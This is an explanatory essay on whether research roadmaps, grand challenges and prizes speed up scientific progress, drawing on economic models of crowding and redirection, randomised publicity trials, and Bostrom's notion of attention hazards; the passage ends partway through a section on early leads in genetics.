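# Do public research roadmaps, grand challenges and prizes speed up a field?

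## What is claimed, and what would count as speeding up a field

Governments, charities, scientific societies and individual scientists often publicly announce what a field should work on next. Some publish a list of promising directions, some set a hard goal and invite everyone to pursue it, and some promise money to whoever reaches a goal first. They generally expect progress to come sooner as a result. For example, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) is part of a government programme that applies artificial intelligence (AI) to science and aims to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade.

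If naming a research direction speeds up progress in it, funders should take care to name good directions, and researchers who worry about a dangerous technology should hesitate before explaining in public how someone might develop it. The second point matters a good deal in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its researchers often warn about a *capability route*, a line of research that could give AI systems a particular new ability, and a reader who wants that ability may read the warning as a recommendation. Both pieces of advice depend on the same claim about how scientists respond when someone points them toward a line of research.

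### Roadmaps, challenges and prizes

A *research roadmap* is a public document that names the directions or milestones a field should pursue, often with dates. Galvin (1998), in *Science Roadmaps*, called it "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry", which the field's leaders put together from what they know and imagine. For example, more than 800 scientists and engineers gave input to a recent U.S. plan for pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026). The plan identifies the technical gaps to close but does not commit the department to any particular level of funding.

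A *grand challenge* is a hard, publicly stated goal meant to draw many researchers, with or without money attached. The Obama White House's *21st Century Grand Challenges* called them "ambitious but achievable goals". The 26 Genesis challenges fit the description, though the department does not call them grand challenges. One is to design new materials with AI so that development takes months instead of decades.

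The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2020) divides prizes into two kinds by timing. A sponsor announces an *inducement prize* in advance, for whoever reaches a stated goal. In 1919 the businessman Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. A *recognition prize*, such as a Nobel Prize, rewards work already done. It sets no target, but it shows other scientists which topics a committee admires, and some may take up those topics.

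The categories overlap. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, ran an inducement prize called the Grand Challenge. It offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert in under ten hours, but no vehicle finished. A *benchmark*, a shared test with a public score on which researchers compare methods or AI models, can work in a similar way without prize money, since everybody can see the leading score and try to beat it.

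### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who say that a roadmap or prize "worked" may mean that more researchers took up the topic, that someone reached the named target earlier, or that the field as a whole learned more than it otherwise would have. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

Suppose 100 scientists study crop diseases, ten on wheat rust and ten on each of nine other diseases, and each scientist produces one useful finding a year. Their professional society publishes a roadmap that makes wheat rust the top priority, and 20 people move to it from the other diseases. The newcomers partly repeat one another's experiments, so each now adds only half a finding a year.

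| | Before | After, if the 20 come from the other diseases | After, if the 20 are new to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers on wheat rust | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Yearly findings on wheat rust | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Yearly findings on other diseases | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| All findings in a year | 100 | 90 | 110 |

In the middle column, attention to wheat rust has tripled and findings about it have doubled, so a remedy probably arrives sooner, but the field as a whole produces a tenth less. Economists use *redirection* for effort that moves to the named topic from other topics, rather than new effort, and *crowding* for the fall in what each extra researcher adds when many pursue the same target. A *switching cost* is what a researcher gives up in time, money and expertise by changing topics. If the 20 migrants need a year to learn about rust before they find anything, the field's total in that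 first year is only 80.

The roadmap may still have been a good decision. The society gained ten findings on rust and gave up 20 on other diseases, which was worthwhile if a finding about rust is worth more than twice as much as one about another disease. But the society cannot learn whether that is true by counting papers on wheat rust, even though they are the easiest thing to count.

A competitor can also reach a target without making progress if the sponsor has described the target badly. The economist Heidi Williams gives an example in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the research on prizes. In 1992, a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical specification and won the competition the next year, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Whirlpool sold fewer than expected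 and never received the prize.

A funder of science should care mostly about total scientific progress. Someone who fears the named target should care about progress towards that target, because a warning that draws researchers from harmless topics to a dangerous one brings the danger sooner, even if science as a whole gains nothing. A finding that roadmaps only redirect effort would therefore disappoint funders, but it would not reassure people who worry about warnings.

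### Why later growth proves little

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the roadmap, challenge, prize or warning. Nobody can observe it, and it is especially hard to guess here because organisers pick topics that already look promising, usually to other people as well. For example, private investors had put more than $10 billion into fusion before the department finished its roadmap, so a surge of fusion research over the next few years would be unsurprising even without the roadmap.

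In 2006 the XPRIZE foundation offered $10 million to a team that could sequence 100 human genomes quickly, accurately and for no more than $10,000 each. Williams, writing before the contest was cancelled, pointed out that several firms had been investing in better sequencing before the announcement. The sponsors may have chosen the technology they expected to be most useful, and other investors may have had the same expectation. On her argument, even a winning entry would not have shown whether the prize had any effect.

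Nobody won the X Prize Foundation's genome-sequencing prize. By the time recruitment began in 2011, the organisers had tightened the goal to $1,000 a genome. Only two entrants came forward while the price of sequencing plummeted, according to Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize*. The foundation cancelled the contest in 2013 because industry had already passed the contest's original goals. XPRIZE nonetheless presents the episode as proof that a bold challenge can speed up progress so much that the world overtakes it. This is possible, since a prize might spur firms that never enter. But there were only two entrants, and industry had its own commercial reasons to cut costs, so it seems more likely that sequencing would have become cheap at much the same pace anyway.

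Success rates do not show whether prizes speed up a field either. Williams mentions a list of about 200 inducement prizes, compiled by the consultancy McKinsey, and sponsors had awarded all but a handful. A rate that high could also result from sponsors choosing goals that somebody was about to reach. She suggests asking whether the technology would have appeared without the prize, and whether the prize brought it sooner or in a better form. Few evaluators of inducement prizes have tried to answer those questions.

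The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, raises the same difficulty in mathematics. Long after it was posed, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a $1 million prize for a proof, and in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had felt drawn to the problem since he was a student. The problem's fame and the arrival of capable AI explain the proof at least as well as the money does.

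Funding that arrives alongside a list of named problems is a further complication. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) appeared less than five weeks after the list of 26 challenges. If research on those problems now grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth came from the list and how much from the money.

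### Finding a fair comparison

Comparing a topic before and after somebody named it is a weaker test than one that also includes a second group, to show what would have happened otherwise. Dimick and Ryan, in *Methods*, explain why in the setting of health policy. If results were improving before the policy began, a before-and-after comparison makes the policy look responsible for an improvement that was coming anyway.

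Randomisation can supply a comparison group. A funder with 40 topics that it considers about equally good could pick 20 by lot and publicise only those. Topics on the verge of a breakthrough would be equally likely to land in either half, so a large difference between the halves a few years later would probably be due to the publicity. The draw could still be lopsided by chance, though this matters less as the number of topics grows. However, funders rarely want to set their priorities by lottery, and a long-range roadmap for a whole field gives an experimenter only one case.

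A fixed schedule can also help rule out the possibility that a society chose a topic because it was already improving. If a society rewards ploughs one year, pumps the next and threshing machines the year after, in an order settled long ago, it cannot be choosing pumps this year because pumps are suddenly improving. This holds only if the schedule is truly fixed, and announcing a topic in advance is not enough by itself. Advance announcements do help later researchers tell when inventors learned what a society wanted. The Royal Agricultural Society of England, which Williams discusses, published the target areas for its contests a year ahead.

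When neither a lottery nor a schedule decided who was treated, researchers often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group. The Institute for Work & Health's *Difference in differences* (2016) explains the method with two towns. Town A makes cyclists wear helmets, and head injuries there fall by 25 per cent. In neighbouring Town B, which has no such rule, they fall by 15 per cent over the same period. Something other than the rule was evidently making cycling safer in both towns, so the analyst credits the rule with only the remaining 10 percentage points. Science News' *Methods of getting results from real-world experiments win 2021 economics Nobel* describes a well-known real application that compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants just across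 the border in Pennsylvania, which had not.

To apply this to science, a researcher would match each named topic with a similar topic that nobody named and compare their growth. The result depends on the assumption that both would have followed the same trend if neither had been named. A committee that knows its field well will tend to break that assumption by choosing topics whose promise does not yet show in publication counts. The comparison can also mislead if a funder names a topic just after an exceptionally good year. The next year will probably be more ordinary, and the naming will look useless or even harmful.

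Redirection creates a problem that the helmet example does not have, since Town A's bylaw does not move injuries to Town B. In the crop-disease example, yearly findings on wheat rust rose by ten, while the average for each other disease fell from ten to about 7.8. A difference-in-differences estimate would show a gain of about 12 findings a year from the roadmap, although the field as a whole produced ten fewer. A study of this type can therefore be good evidence that a topic gained relative to others, but leave open whether the field gained. Naming one topic can also benefit the comparison group, as Williams notes in the case of vaccines. Once sponsors have promised to buy one vaccine in bulk, other donors may shift their money from it to different vaccines, and a comparison with those would make the promise look less effective than it was. She suggests that vaccines from an earlier period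 might make a better comparison.

### Attention hazard

Much of the vocabulary for discussing the worry about naming dangerous directions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the term refers to a risk, the research group Convergence Analysis points out, a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group prefers the term "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm.

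Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by what spreads. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and a demonstration that such a bomb is possible can encourage others to build one.

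In December 2026 the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). In Bostrom's terms, the methods are a data hazard. The announcement still carries some idea hazard, because other laboratories now know that such weaknesses exist and that an AI model can help find them. But it also gives everyone who runs a vulnerable system a reason to move quickly to newer standards without those weaknesses.

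*Attention hazard* is the part of the risk that comes from drawing attention to something already known or public. Bostrom argues that repeating a published fact can do harm because there are countless ways to do damage, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the best one. Suppose an adversary has 100 equally plausible avenues, only one of which works, and the means to explore five. The chance of finding the one that works is 5 per cent. If a respected expert then warns about that avenue, the adversary will almost certainly try it, though the expert has revealed no new fact. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at concentrating on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

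By the same arithmetic, a warning changes nothing if the avenue was already among the five that the adversary meant to try. Silence also has drawbacks, because defenders need to hear about the danger, and clumsy attempts at secrecy can draw attention to what they are meant to hide. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

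Bostrom catalogued possible harms and deliberately left aside how common or serious they are. He assumes that drawing attention to a capability can bring it closer, which is the effect funders hope for. A warning does this only if people who could build the capability notice the warning, some of them change what they work on as a result, and the change gets them there sooner than they otherwise would have. A roadmap must go through the same steps to speed up its target, so evidence about roadmaps and prizes also bears on warnings. The comparison is imperfect because a roadmap usually carries an institution's approval and often a prospect of money, while a warning offers neither. The record of funders may therefore overstate what a warning can do.

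## What economic models predict

Economists have long studied how people choose what to invent or discover when others are competing for the same reward. Their models help explain how a public target could speed up research or slow it down, and which facts determine the effect. The models describe simplified worlds, so they aren't evidence that any actual roadmap or prize worked.

### How a target can help or hinder

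Researchers may not know which problems matter most. A hospital might need a ten-minute test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, while the chemists who could develop it work on something else because they don't know it is needed. Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011) conclude in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* that prizes are likely to suit such cases, where a sponsor can specify its need but does not know which technology will meet it.

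A target can also bring together people whose work is useful only in combination. Someone who designs motors for electric aircraft has little reason to start until someone else is improving the batteries, and the battery chemist may be waiting for the motor. If a respected body announces the goal and each sees that the other takes it seriously, both may begin. Prize entrants respond to publicity and reputation as well as to cash, according to *10 Must-Reads on Prizes*, a guide to the research by Challenge Works, an organisation that runs prizes.

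But seeing others join in can mislead. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) describes two firms that each have some private information about a project's value. Each may invest because it sees the other investing and wrongly assumes that its rival has had good news. *Research Bubbles* (Gersbach and Komarov, 2020) models a government that relies on the judgement of researchers already active in an area. Since those researchers chose the area themselves, they may be too optimistic about it. A roadmap written by a field's enthusiasts may be too optimistic for the same reason.

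When several teams pursue the same target, they may repeat one another's experiments, and each has a reason to hide dead ends it would otherwise have shared. They may also hurry and skimp on anything the rules do not measure. Challenge Works summarises a model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag in which contestants for a pure cash prize put far too little effort into qualities that the sponsor cannot specify in advance, such as usability. Letting the winner keep a patent helps, because the winner then earns more from a product that people want to use. Researchers with one promising option may also stop looking for better ones, which economists compare to searching only under a streetlight.

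### What a sponsor has to know

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares three ways of paying for an invention. A patent lets the inventor exclude competitors for some years and charge high prices. A prize is a fixed sum for whoever succeeds, and in Wright's comparison anyone may then use the invention. Under a research contract, the sponsor pays a chosen team to do the work.

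Williams explains that a prize or a contract is generally better than a patent if the sponsor knows the costs and benefits of the research as well as the researchers do. Any of the three can pay for the research, but a patent also raises the price of the product, so some people go without it even though they would pay what it costs to make. The taxes that fund a prize also do some harm, but they spread the burden over many more people.

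Sponsors usually know less than that, which is the main argument for patents. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives the example of a nineteenth-century billiard ball manufacturer that offered a prize for a substitute for ivory. John Hyatt invented celluloid to win it, realised the material had many other uses, and took a patent instead. The manufacturer was thinking only about billiard balls, so it could hardly have set the right reward. Patent holders earn money only if somebody wants the product, so inventors have a reason to drop projects they know are poor, and no official has to identify the good ones.

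According to Challenge Works' account of Wright's model, contracts are best for predictable work that will probably succeed, while prizes are best when the problem is hard but not wildly speculative and capable researchers are scarce. Scarcity probably helps because it limits how many teams can compete.

A large prize may attract too many teams. Economists call this a *common-pool problem*, by analogy with a fishery that anyone may enter. Each new boat takes part of its catch from the other boats, so boats keep arriving long after new ones add much to the total catch.

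Suppose a vaccine would be worth $100 million to society. Each team that tries to develop it spends $10 million and has a 50 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The first team adds $50 million of expected value, the second $25 million and the third $12.5 million. A fourth would add only $6.25 million, which is less than it would spend, so society does best with three teams. They have an 87.5 per cent chance of producing the vaccine, and the expected gain after costs is $57.5 million.

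Now the sponsor offers the full $100 million as a prize. Nine teams can enter, and each still expects to win about $11 million, a little more than it spends. The chance of getting a vaccine rises to 99.8 per cent, but the teams spend $90 million between them and the net gain falls to less than $10 million. The six extra teams cost society more than the added chance of a vaccine is worth. A prize of $40 million would have attracted exactly three teams, but the sponsor would need to know their costs and chances of success to calculate that.

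Challenge Works says a well-informed sponsor should set the prize equal to the invention's social value. Gallini and Scotchmer recommend this only when a single firm is qualified to do the research, and the vaccine example suggests why. But a prize that is too small attracts nobody. Maurer and Scotchmer cite a drug-industry estimate that fewer than one in five development efforts produces a successful drug. If only successes earn a reward, that reward must be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

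Maurer and Scotchmer also point out that Wright's model treats the production of knowledge as a process that everybody understands, so it excludes ideas that only one person would have had. A sponsor can announce a prize for a known need, but it cannot easily set a performance standard for something nobody has thought of. Similarly, roadmaps can direct people to needs that their authors recognise, possibly at the expense of ideas that would have surprised those authors.

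### Crowding into popular problems

Wright compares ways to pay for a single invention, while Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, model how researchers divide themselves among many problems. The number of researchers is fixed, so anyone who joins one problem has to leave or forgo another. Everybody knows what each problem is worth, and researchers go wherever they expect to earn most. Whoever solves a problem first receives its full value to society. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume this to rule out the familiar explanation that inventors neglect useful work because others capture the benefits.

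The model starts with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two researchers on the same problem have a combined chance of only 1/2, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

If there is only one round of research, the expected value to society is 1.5 whether the two researchers work on the same problem or different ones. The choice makes a large difference to the researchers, though. If one is already working on the more valuable problem, the other can expect 0.75 from joining and only 0.375 from working on the less valuable one. Joining adds only 0.375 to the expected value of research on the more valuable problem, and the other 0.375 that the newcomer expects comes out of the first researcher's expected winnings.

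With a second round, society does slightly better if the two researchers begin on different problems (about 2.55 against 2.50), because both can work on the valuable problem in the second round if it is still unsolved. But "Good problems are tackled too soon", as the paper puts it, because each researcher still expects to earn more by starting on the valuable problem at once than by waiting and risking that somebody else solves it.

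In a model with many researchers and problems, Hopenhayn and Squintani find under fairly general conditions that competitors put too much effort into "hot" areas and too little into the rest. Hot areas are those with a high expected return per researcher, so an area can be hot because its problems are easy or because they are important. The misallocation arises because nobody owns the problems, and patents do not correct it because they only give people rights over solutions.

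The gap between competition and the best allocation depends heavily on the assumptions. In a version of the model where researchers never move on after a discovery, the best allocation produces at most about 20 per cent more value than competition. When researchers move on and pay a switching cost each time, competition delivers only 28 per cent of the best possible value, according to one rough calculation.

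In the version of the model behind the second figure, the problems solved each year are worth the same under competition as under the best allocation. The loss consists entirely of switching costs, because many researchers work on each good problem, one solves it, and the rest have to start on another. Lowering the cost of each switch would not reduce the total, since even more researchers would then crowd onto each good problem. The calculation also takes its spread of problem values from estimates for patents, which may be a poor guide to basic science.

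A public target can reduce or worsen the imbalance in research, depending on the topic it names. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that prizes have encouraged work in areas with low returns, such as drugs for rare diseases, which corrects the imbalance in their model. But they think some prizes, along with ordinary academic ambition, plausibly lead scientists to compete for a few high-profile breakthroughs. A grand challenge on an already fashionable topic would probably have that effect too.

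*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) models two other distortions. Firms race towards easy but less valuable projects, and they also favour difficult inventions when they can keep more of the benefit. To correct this, a policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes depend only on the invention delivered, so they may fail to improve the direction of research. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, such policies could even be worse than no policy.

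Crowding is not always a mistake, however. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that in Bryan and Lemus's setting, researchers can switch problems freely and do not duplicate one another's work. Under those conditions, it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable problem, solve it and move to the next. The case against hot topics therefore depends on duplication and switching costs, which differ between fields.

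Mandler (2011) considers scientists who each choose the project with the highest expected value. They tend to pick slight variations on existing work, although new lines of research would eventually lead to more valuable projects. Less communication among scientists can reduce this problem, which counts against trying to help a field by telling all its members about the same promising topic.

### From more researchers to earlier discovery

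In a simple model of how quickly researchers solve a problem, *N* researchers make a discovery at an average rate of λ*N*^θ per year, where λ reflects how tractable the problem is and θ measures crowding. If θ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If θ is below 1, each newcomer adds less than the one before. Hopenhayn and Squintani use a rate of this form in part of their analysis, though they write the exponent differently.

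If the rate stays constant, the expected wait is 1/(λ*N*^θ) years, so adding 40 per cent more researchers divides the wait by 1.4^θ. The table applies this to an invented problem with an expected wait of ten years. A large study of recognition prizes found about 40 per cent more papers on prizewinning topics than on similar topics.

| Illustration | Increase in the discovery rate | Expected wait | Chance of discovery within ten years |
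|---|---|---|---|
| Original number of researchers | none | 10 years | 63% |
| 40% more, θ = 1 | 40% | 7.1 years | 75% |
| 40% more, θ = 0.5 | 18% | 8.5 years | 69% |
| 40% more, θ = 0.25 | 9% | 9.2 years | 66% |

If the newcomers publish as often as everyone else, the number of papers on the topic rises by 40 per cent whatever the value of θ. But the wait falls by almost three years if θ is 1 (no crowding), and by less than ten months if θ is 0.25. The growth in papers therefore does not measure how much faster the field advances. To halve the wait, a sponsor would need twice as many researchers if θ is 1, four times as many if it is 0.5, and sixteen times as many if it is 0.25.

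The last column shows why a single success proves little. Without any newcomers, researchers would solve this problem within ten years 63 per cent of the time. If θ is 0.5, the newcomers raise that to 69 per cent, a difference too small to detect from one grand challenge or even a dozen.

Researchers who move to the named problem may also leave useful work behind. Suppose that 100 researchers work on each of two equally hard problems, both with an expected wait of ten years, and that a roadmap names one problem and draws 40 researchers from the other. If θ is 0.5, the expected wait for the named problem falls to 8.5 years and the wait for the other rises to 12.9. The field's combined rate of discovery falls by about 2 per cent, before counting any switching costs.

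Evidence on the value of θ is scarce. Hopenhayn and Squintani assume crowding and do not measure it. They argue that rival teams often have to go through the same intermediate steps and keep their results secret, so doubling the number of teams usually does not double the rate of discovery. Their argument is about races for patents, and scientists who publish as they go may duplicate less. In a very small field, θ might exceed 1 for a while, because the first few newcomers can share tools and check one another's work.

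θ is hard to estimate from history because researchers flock to problems that already look nearly solved. Applying the models also requires measuring how many people change topics because somebody named a target, and what they would have worked on otherwise. Switching costs matter too, and research on funding calls suggests that they are high. According to Challenge Works, which has an interest in promoting prizes, the few studies with a convincing comparison point to benefits for intermediate outcomes. That leaves open how much sooner anyone reached the goal.

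## Randomised experiments on attention and contests

Several teams have tested how researchers respond to publicity by randomly choosing which topics or papers to publicise. Most counted words, downloads or citations, because these change within months or a few years.

### New Wikipedia articles

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, tested whether adding a scientific topic to Wikipedia changes what scientists write. They paid PhD students $100 an article to write about topics that Wikipedia lacked, then uploaded a random half of the articles. They also needed the text of the unpublished half, because their method compares each article's wording with that of later journal papers.

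The main trial was in chemistry. The students checked Wikipedia against textbooks and course syllabuses from leading universities. It already covered 93 per cent of advanced undergraduate topics but only 47 per cent of master's-level topics, so they wrote about the latter. They produced 43 articles of about 240 words each, on subjects such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The uploaded articles went live in January 2015 and drew more than 4,400 views per article each month.

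Thompson and Hanley used *cosine similarity* rather than citations, because scientists rarely cite an encyclopedia even when they use one. If **a** and **b** are lists of how often each word appears in two texts, their similarity is **a**·**b** / (‖**a**‖‖**b**‖). The result is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Rare words count for more, because "graphene" is a better clue to a paper's subject than "also". They applied the measure to 50 leading chemistry journals, comparing papers from the six months before the upload with papers from three to nine months after it.

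The average similarity between a journal paper and one of the unpublished articles began at 1.48 per cent and fell by 0.026 percentage points as chemists moved on to other subjects. Similarity to the uploaded articles ended 0.033 points higher than if it had fallen by the same amount, a difference of about 2 per cent of the starting level. Innovation Growth Lab's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, a summary of another draft, puts the influence at roughly one word in 830 in related papers.

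The average effect is small partly because most chemistry papers have nothing to do with any given Wikipedia article. Thompson and Hanley calculate that if the whole effect fell on the most similar 4 per cent of papers, each upload influenced about 41 papers published by Elsevier and perhaps 250 across all publishers. A 2 per cent change in each of 250 papers is equivalent to five or six whole papers, at a cost of about $18 each. They put the cost of the same influence through ordinary research grants at $2,200. Both figures are rough, but the gap is so large that Wikipedia would still be cheaper even if they were considerably wrong.

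It is less clear that the articles changed what chemists worked on. The effect was strongest in introductions, where authors relate their work to the rest of the field, and about half as large in methods sections. A chemist whose paper came out six months after the upload had probably finished most of the experiments before reading the Wikipedia article. Thompson and Hanley acknowledge that their study period may have been too short to detect changes in method, but they could not easily extend it because Wikipedia's editors keep rewriting the articles.

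The trial also randomised which papers Wikipedia cited, since each new article had two or three academic references. In two of the statistical models, papers listed in the uploaded articles later received 91 per cent more citations than papers listed in the unpublished ones. The 91 per cent estimate is uncertain because a third model showed no clear difference and the comparison covered only about a hundred papers.

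Thompson and Hanley ran a second trial with 45 articles on econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods. The uploaded articles attracted only about 100 views a month, and they moved the results to an appendix because they considered the test too weak. Average similarity still rose by a statistically significant 0.022 points, although the median showed no clear change.

An early news report, *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), described the effect as stronger in developing countries, where fewer scientists can read subscription journals. In the 2019 revision, the effect was strongest in the richest countries and undetectable in the poorest. The difference between countries deserves little weight because it reversed between drafts, but the overall effect on wording appears in both.

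### Promoting individual papers

People usually find a Wikipedia article because they are looking for its subject, whereas a social media post reaches people who were not looking. Randomised trials have produced conflicting results on whether such posts lead to more citations.

In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (2021), Luc, Archer and colleagues randomly chose half of 112 thoracic surgery journal articles to promote on Twitter. One surgeon posted each promoted article and 11 colleagues reposted it, to a combined following of more than 50,000. After a year, the promoted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

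Phil Davis, a publishing consultant who writes for The Scholarly Kitchen (2020), rebuilt the dataset from a published list of the articles and found almost no difference. About 2.4 years after publication, the promoted articles averaged 5.5 citations and the others 4.9, a gap that chance could easily explain. Citations accumulate, so a real lead of 2.4 citations after one year should not have shrunk to 0.6 unless the unpromoted articles caught up remarkably fast. Davis's list also included 16 editorials and three reviews, which the study's rules excluded. The surgeons stood by their results but would not send Davis their data, citing intellectual property rights, The Scholarly Kitchen reported.

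A larger trial, *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), came closer to how scientists normally use social media. Branch, Côté and colleagues, 11 life scientists with an average of about 15,000 followers, each posted once a month about a randomly chosen paper from a journal in their field. Four other papers from the same journal served as controls. In the five journals with download data, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the post. Three years later, the 110 promoted papers had 7 per cent more citations than the 440 controls in one database and 12 per cent more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

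This does not rule out a modest benefit. Branch and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 330 promoted papers to confirm a 12 per cent increase in citations and 770 to confirm a 7 per cent one. They also describe a cardiology trial that found 12 per cent more citations, but the journals had made the promoted articles free to read for a day. The result is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for how unevenly citations are spread. In another trial, a headache journal promoted 24 papers through press releases, videos, blogs and several social networks. Citations rose by 11 to 19 per cent, depending on the database.

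The longest follow-up found no gain in citations. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, counted citations to 177 neurosurgery articles four and a half years after a journal had posted a random half of them on social media, once each. The promoted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, and this difference too could be due to chance. A single post probably adds few citations or none, while a sustained campaign may add 10 or 20 per cent.

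An older study suggests that publicity can have a much larger effect when it is scarce. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, studied how newspaper coverage affects medical science (UCSD, 1991). Newspapers report the findings they consider important, and scientists would probably cite many of those anyway. To separate the effect of publicity from that of selection, Phillips used a three-month strike at the *New York Times* in 1978. *How do the media report cancer research?* explains that staff kept preparing a newspaper that was never distributed, so he could identify medical papers that journalists had selected but the public never read about. Thompson and Hanley report his estimate that publication in the *Times* raised a paper's first-year citations by 72.8 per cent, beyond any effect of selection.

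The strike did not assign coverage at random, and its three months yielded only a small number of papers. But it separated the effect of publicity from the journalists' judgement, which few later studies of press coverage could do. Doctors in 1978 had no internet and few other ways to hear about research outside their own journals, so they may have learned from the *Times* about papers they would otherwise have missed. Scientists today, by contrast, can see hundreds of posts in a day.

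Adding a citation also takes very little effort. Researchers can cite a paper without changing an experiment, let alone doing the work of moving to a new topic. These trials therefore measure the first step from publicity to progress, and researchers may respond much less when doing so would take years of work.

### When a promising lead narrows the search

Publicity can also affect what researchers leave unexplored. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) asked whether true information about one good option can leave a group worse off. They built a mathematical model, had people play it as a game for money, and looked for the same pattern in genetics.

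In the game, five players face five mountains, each hiding one gem. Each mountain has a 60 per cent chance of holding a topaz, 20 per cent a ruby and 20 per cent a diamond. In one version, a topaz is worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Each round has two periods. In the first period, the players choose mountains one after another, and at the end everyone sees which gems the group has found. In the second period, they choose again, with the gems in the same places. Players who choose the same mountain each receive the full value of its gem.

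If nobody knows anything at the start, an unexplored mountain is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4 on average. The players lose nothing by spreading out, so they explore all five mountains and then all choose the best gem. The chance that at least one mountain holds a diamond is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

If the organisers reveal a ruby before the round begins, each player does better by taking it in both periods than by exploring. Anyone who explores another mountain gives up a guaranteed 6 for an average of 4, a loss of 2. The explorer has a one in five chance of finding a diamond, which would be worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period, so the expected gain is only 1.

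| Average value per player | Nothing revealed | Ruby revealed |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Second period | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Whole round | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Chance that the group finds a diamond | 67% | 0% |

The group loses because discoveries are shared. The first player to explore would pay 2 and give each of the five players an expected gain of 1, or 5 in total. Exploring is worthwhile for the group but not for the explorer, so each player would rather wait for somebody else to do it, which economists call *free-riding*.

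In general, everyone chooses the known project when *M* − *E* > *p*(*H* − *M*), where *M* is its value, *E* the average value of an unexplored project, *H* the value of a breakthrough and *p* the chance of finding one in a single attempt. If diamonds were worth 20, players would give up 0.2 on average by exploring, for an expected gain of 2.8, so they would ignore the ruby. If diamonds were extremely rare, the group would be right to settle for the ruby. The harm arises when breakthroughs are uncommon but still worth looking for.

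Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, mostly students, through the University of Vienna's economics laboratory in December 2024. Each person played 20 rounds. When a ruby was revealed, the share of unknown mountains that groups explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds where a diamond existed, the chance of finding one fell by 56 percentage points. Earnings fell by only about 5 per cent, since a ruby is a decent prize. A scientific field in the same position could keep producing respectable results without its members ever noticing what they had missed.

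The effect depended on which gem the organisers revealed. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, because players avoided it. Revealing a diamond raised earnings sharply and made further exploration pointless. In this game, public information is therefore harmful only when it reveals an option good enough to stop players searching but not the best available.

Competition changed the effect of revealing a ruby. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could profit from it, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by about 20 points and no longer lowered earnings. When only the first player could profit, it had no effect on exploration, because everyone else had to look elsewhere anyway. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that competition makes researchers crowd into the best problems, but their researchers race to solve a problem nobody has solved, while the players in Vienna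 decide whether to settle for a result they already have. A reward for being first could plausibly make crowding worse and still discourage people from settling.

### Early leads in genetics

Scientists looking for the genetic cause of a disease can choose from more than 19,000 genes and read one another's results. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Others followed that lead, and nobody identified the true cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, turned up only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

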